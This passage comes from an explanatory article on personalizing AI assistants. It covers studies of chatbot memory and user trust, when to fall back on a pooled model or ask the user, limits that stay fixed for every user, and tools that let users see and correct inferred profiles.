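Most of these concerns are about effects that build up over time. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no personal information, a second group's had summaries of earlier sessions, and a third group's had a summary of a long survey the participant had filled in beforehand.

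Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but it changed little. Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more useful and competent, with similar increases in each group. Personalization didn't make people accept more impossible suggestions or regret what they had shared. Repeated use, or something else that changed over the week, explains these trends better than personalization. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because it had no group without a chatbot.

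There were some differences:

- After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice. The group with session summaries showed this before any summaries existed, so the instruction to personalize may have caused it. The survey group caught up over the week.
- People whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions disclosed personal details at a faster-growing rate, although they didn't report more intimate conversations.
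- After the study, the survey group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalization, whose comfort had fallen.

The first two findings come from exploratory analyses without correction for multiple tests. The chatbots also had instructions not to guess facts that participants hadn't stated, and none of them learned from preference pairs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about systems that infer tastes or optimize a predicted reward.

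### When to fall back on the pooled model

A new user who has given no answers should get the pooled model's behaviour. Kirk and colleagues trained generic vectors for such users by using each preference pair twice, once with the person's own vectors and once with the generic ones.

After that, a developer should give the personal part only as much weight as is justified by tests on held-out people with the same number of answers. The pooled model can also limit the damage from a bad personal estimate by removing weak drafts before the personal model chooses. If it correctly classified Ana's one-liner as incomplete and removed it, best-of-16 would show her a short, complete answer 97% of the time, raising the average true value from −0.13 to 0.97.

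In *UXBench Pro* (2026), responses written with a user profile won 62.8% of comparisons for expressive users but only 39.5% for silent users. Personalization also helped less as the conversation became more informative. The model should therefore follow Ana's current request when it conflicts with her predicted preferences.

When a system is uncertain about a user's preferences, it can also ask. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed annotators 500 dialogues and had them choose among ways of responding. Acting directly on a preference made up 90.4% of choices when the user had clearly stated it, but only 8.5% when the evidence was ambiguous. In ambiguous cases, most people wanted the assistant to ask, confirm or offer options, yet eight language models mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of them. When told which strategy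 to use, the models carried it out 95% of the time. A developer could therefore have a separate component decide when to ask, using the uncertainty in the user's estimated preferences.

### Limits that stay the same for everyone

Gârbacea separates what a system may adapt from what it must not:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
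| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, harm to other people |

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) makes a similar distinction and recommends stronger consent before a system uses inferences about a user's health, politics, religion or emotional state.

A single response can involve more than one category. Ana can choose how long her answer is, but the deadline for contesting an eviction is safety-critical, so the system may shorten everything except that. It should enforce such limits with a filter, not a penalty in the score. If the penalty for omitting the deadline is 3 points, a draft that omits it still outscores one that includes it when its predicted personal reward is 4 points higher, and best-of-N selects for such drafts.

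### Letting users see and correct the profile

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows people what a language model could infer from their ChatGPT histories and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users judged 215 inferences about themselves. They reacted with more curiosity than distress, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable, usually because it was wrong or because they didn't want the system to know or use it. Some wanted to correct or remove such inferences, while others only wanted to restrict who could use them. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider doing so.

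A single delete button therefore isn't enough. *Vision* (2026) suggests short replies such as "not true for me", "only when I am alone" and "do not use this information". People can make such changes directly in a plain-text profile, like the one that *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) gives each user of a recommender.

When a system stores a user's preferences as weights or a vector, she has no text to edit. A developer can instead show her a few pairs of responses with the system's predicted choices and let her correct the wrong predictions. Her corrections also provide new preference pairs. If she rejects an inference, the system has to stop using the answers that led to it, or it will make the same inference at the next update.
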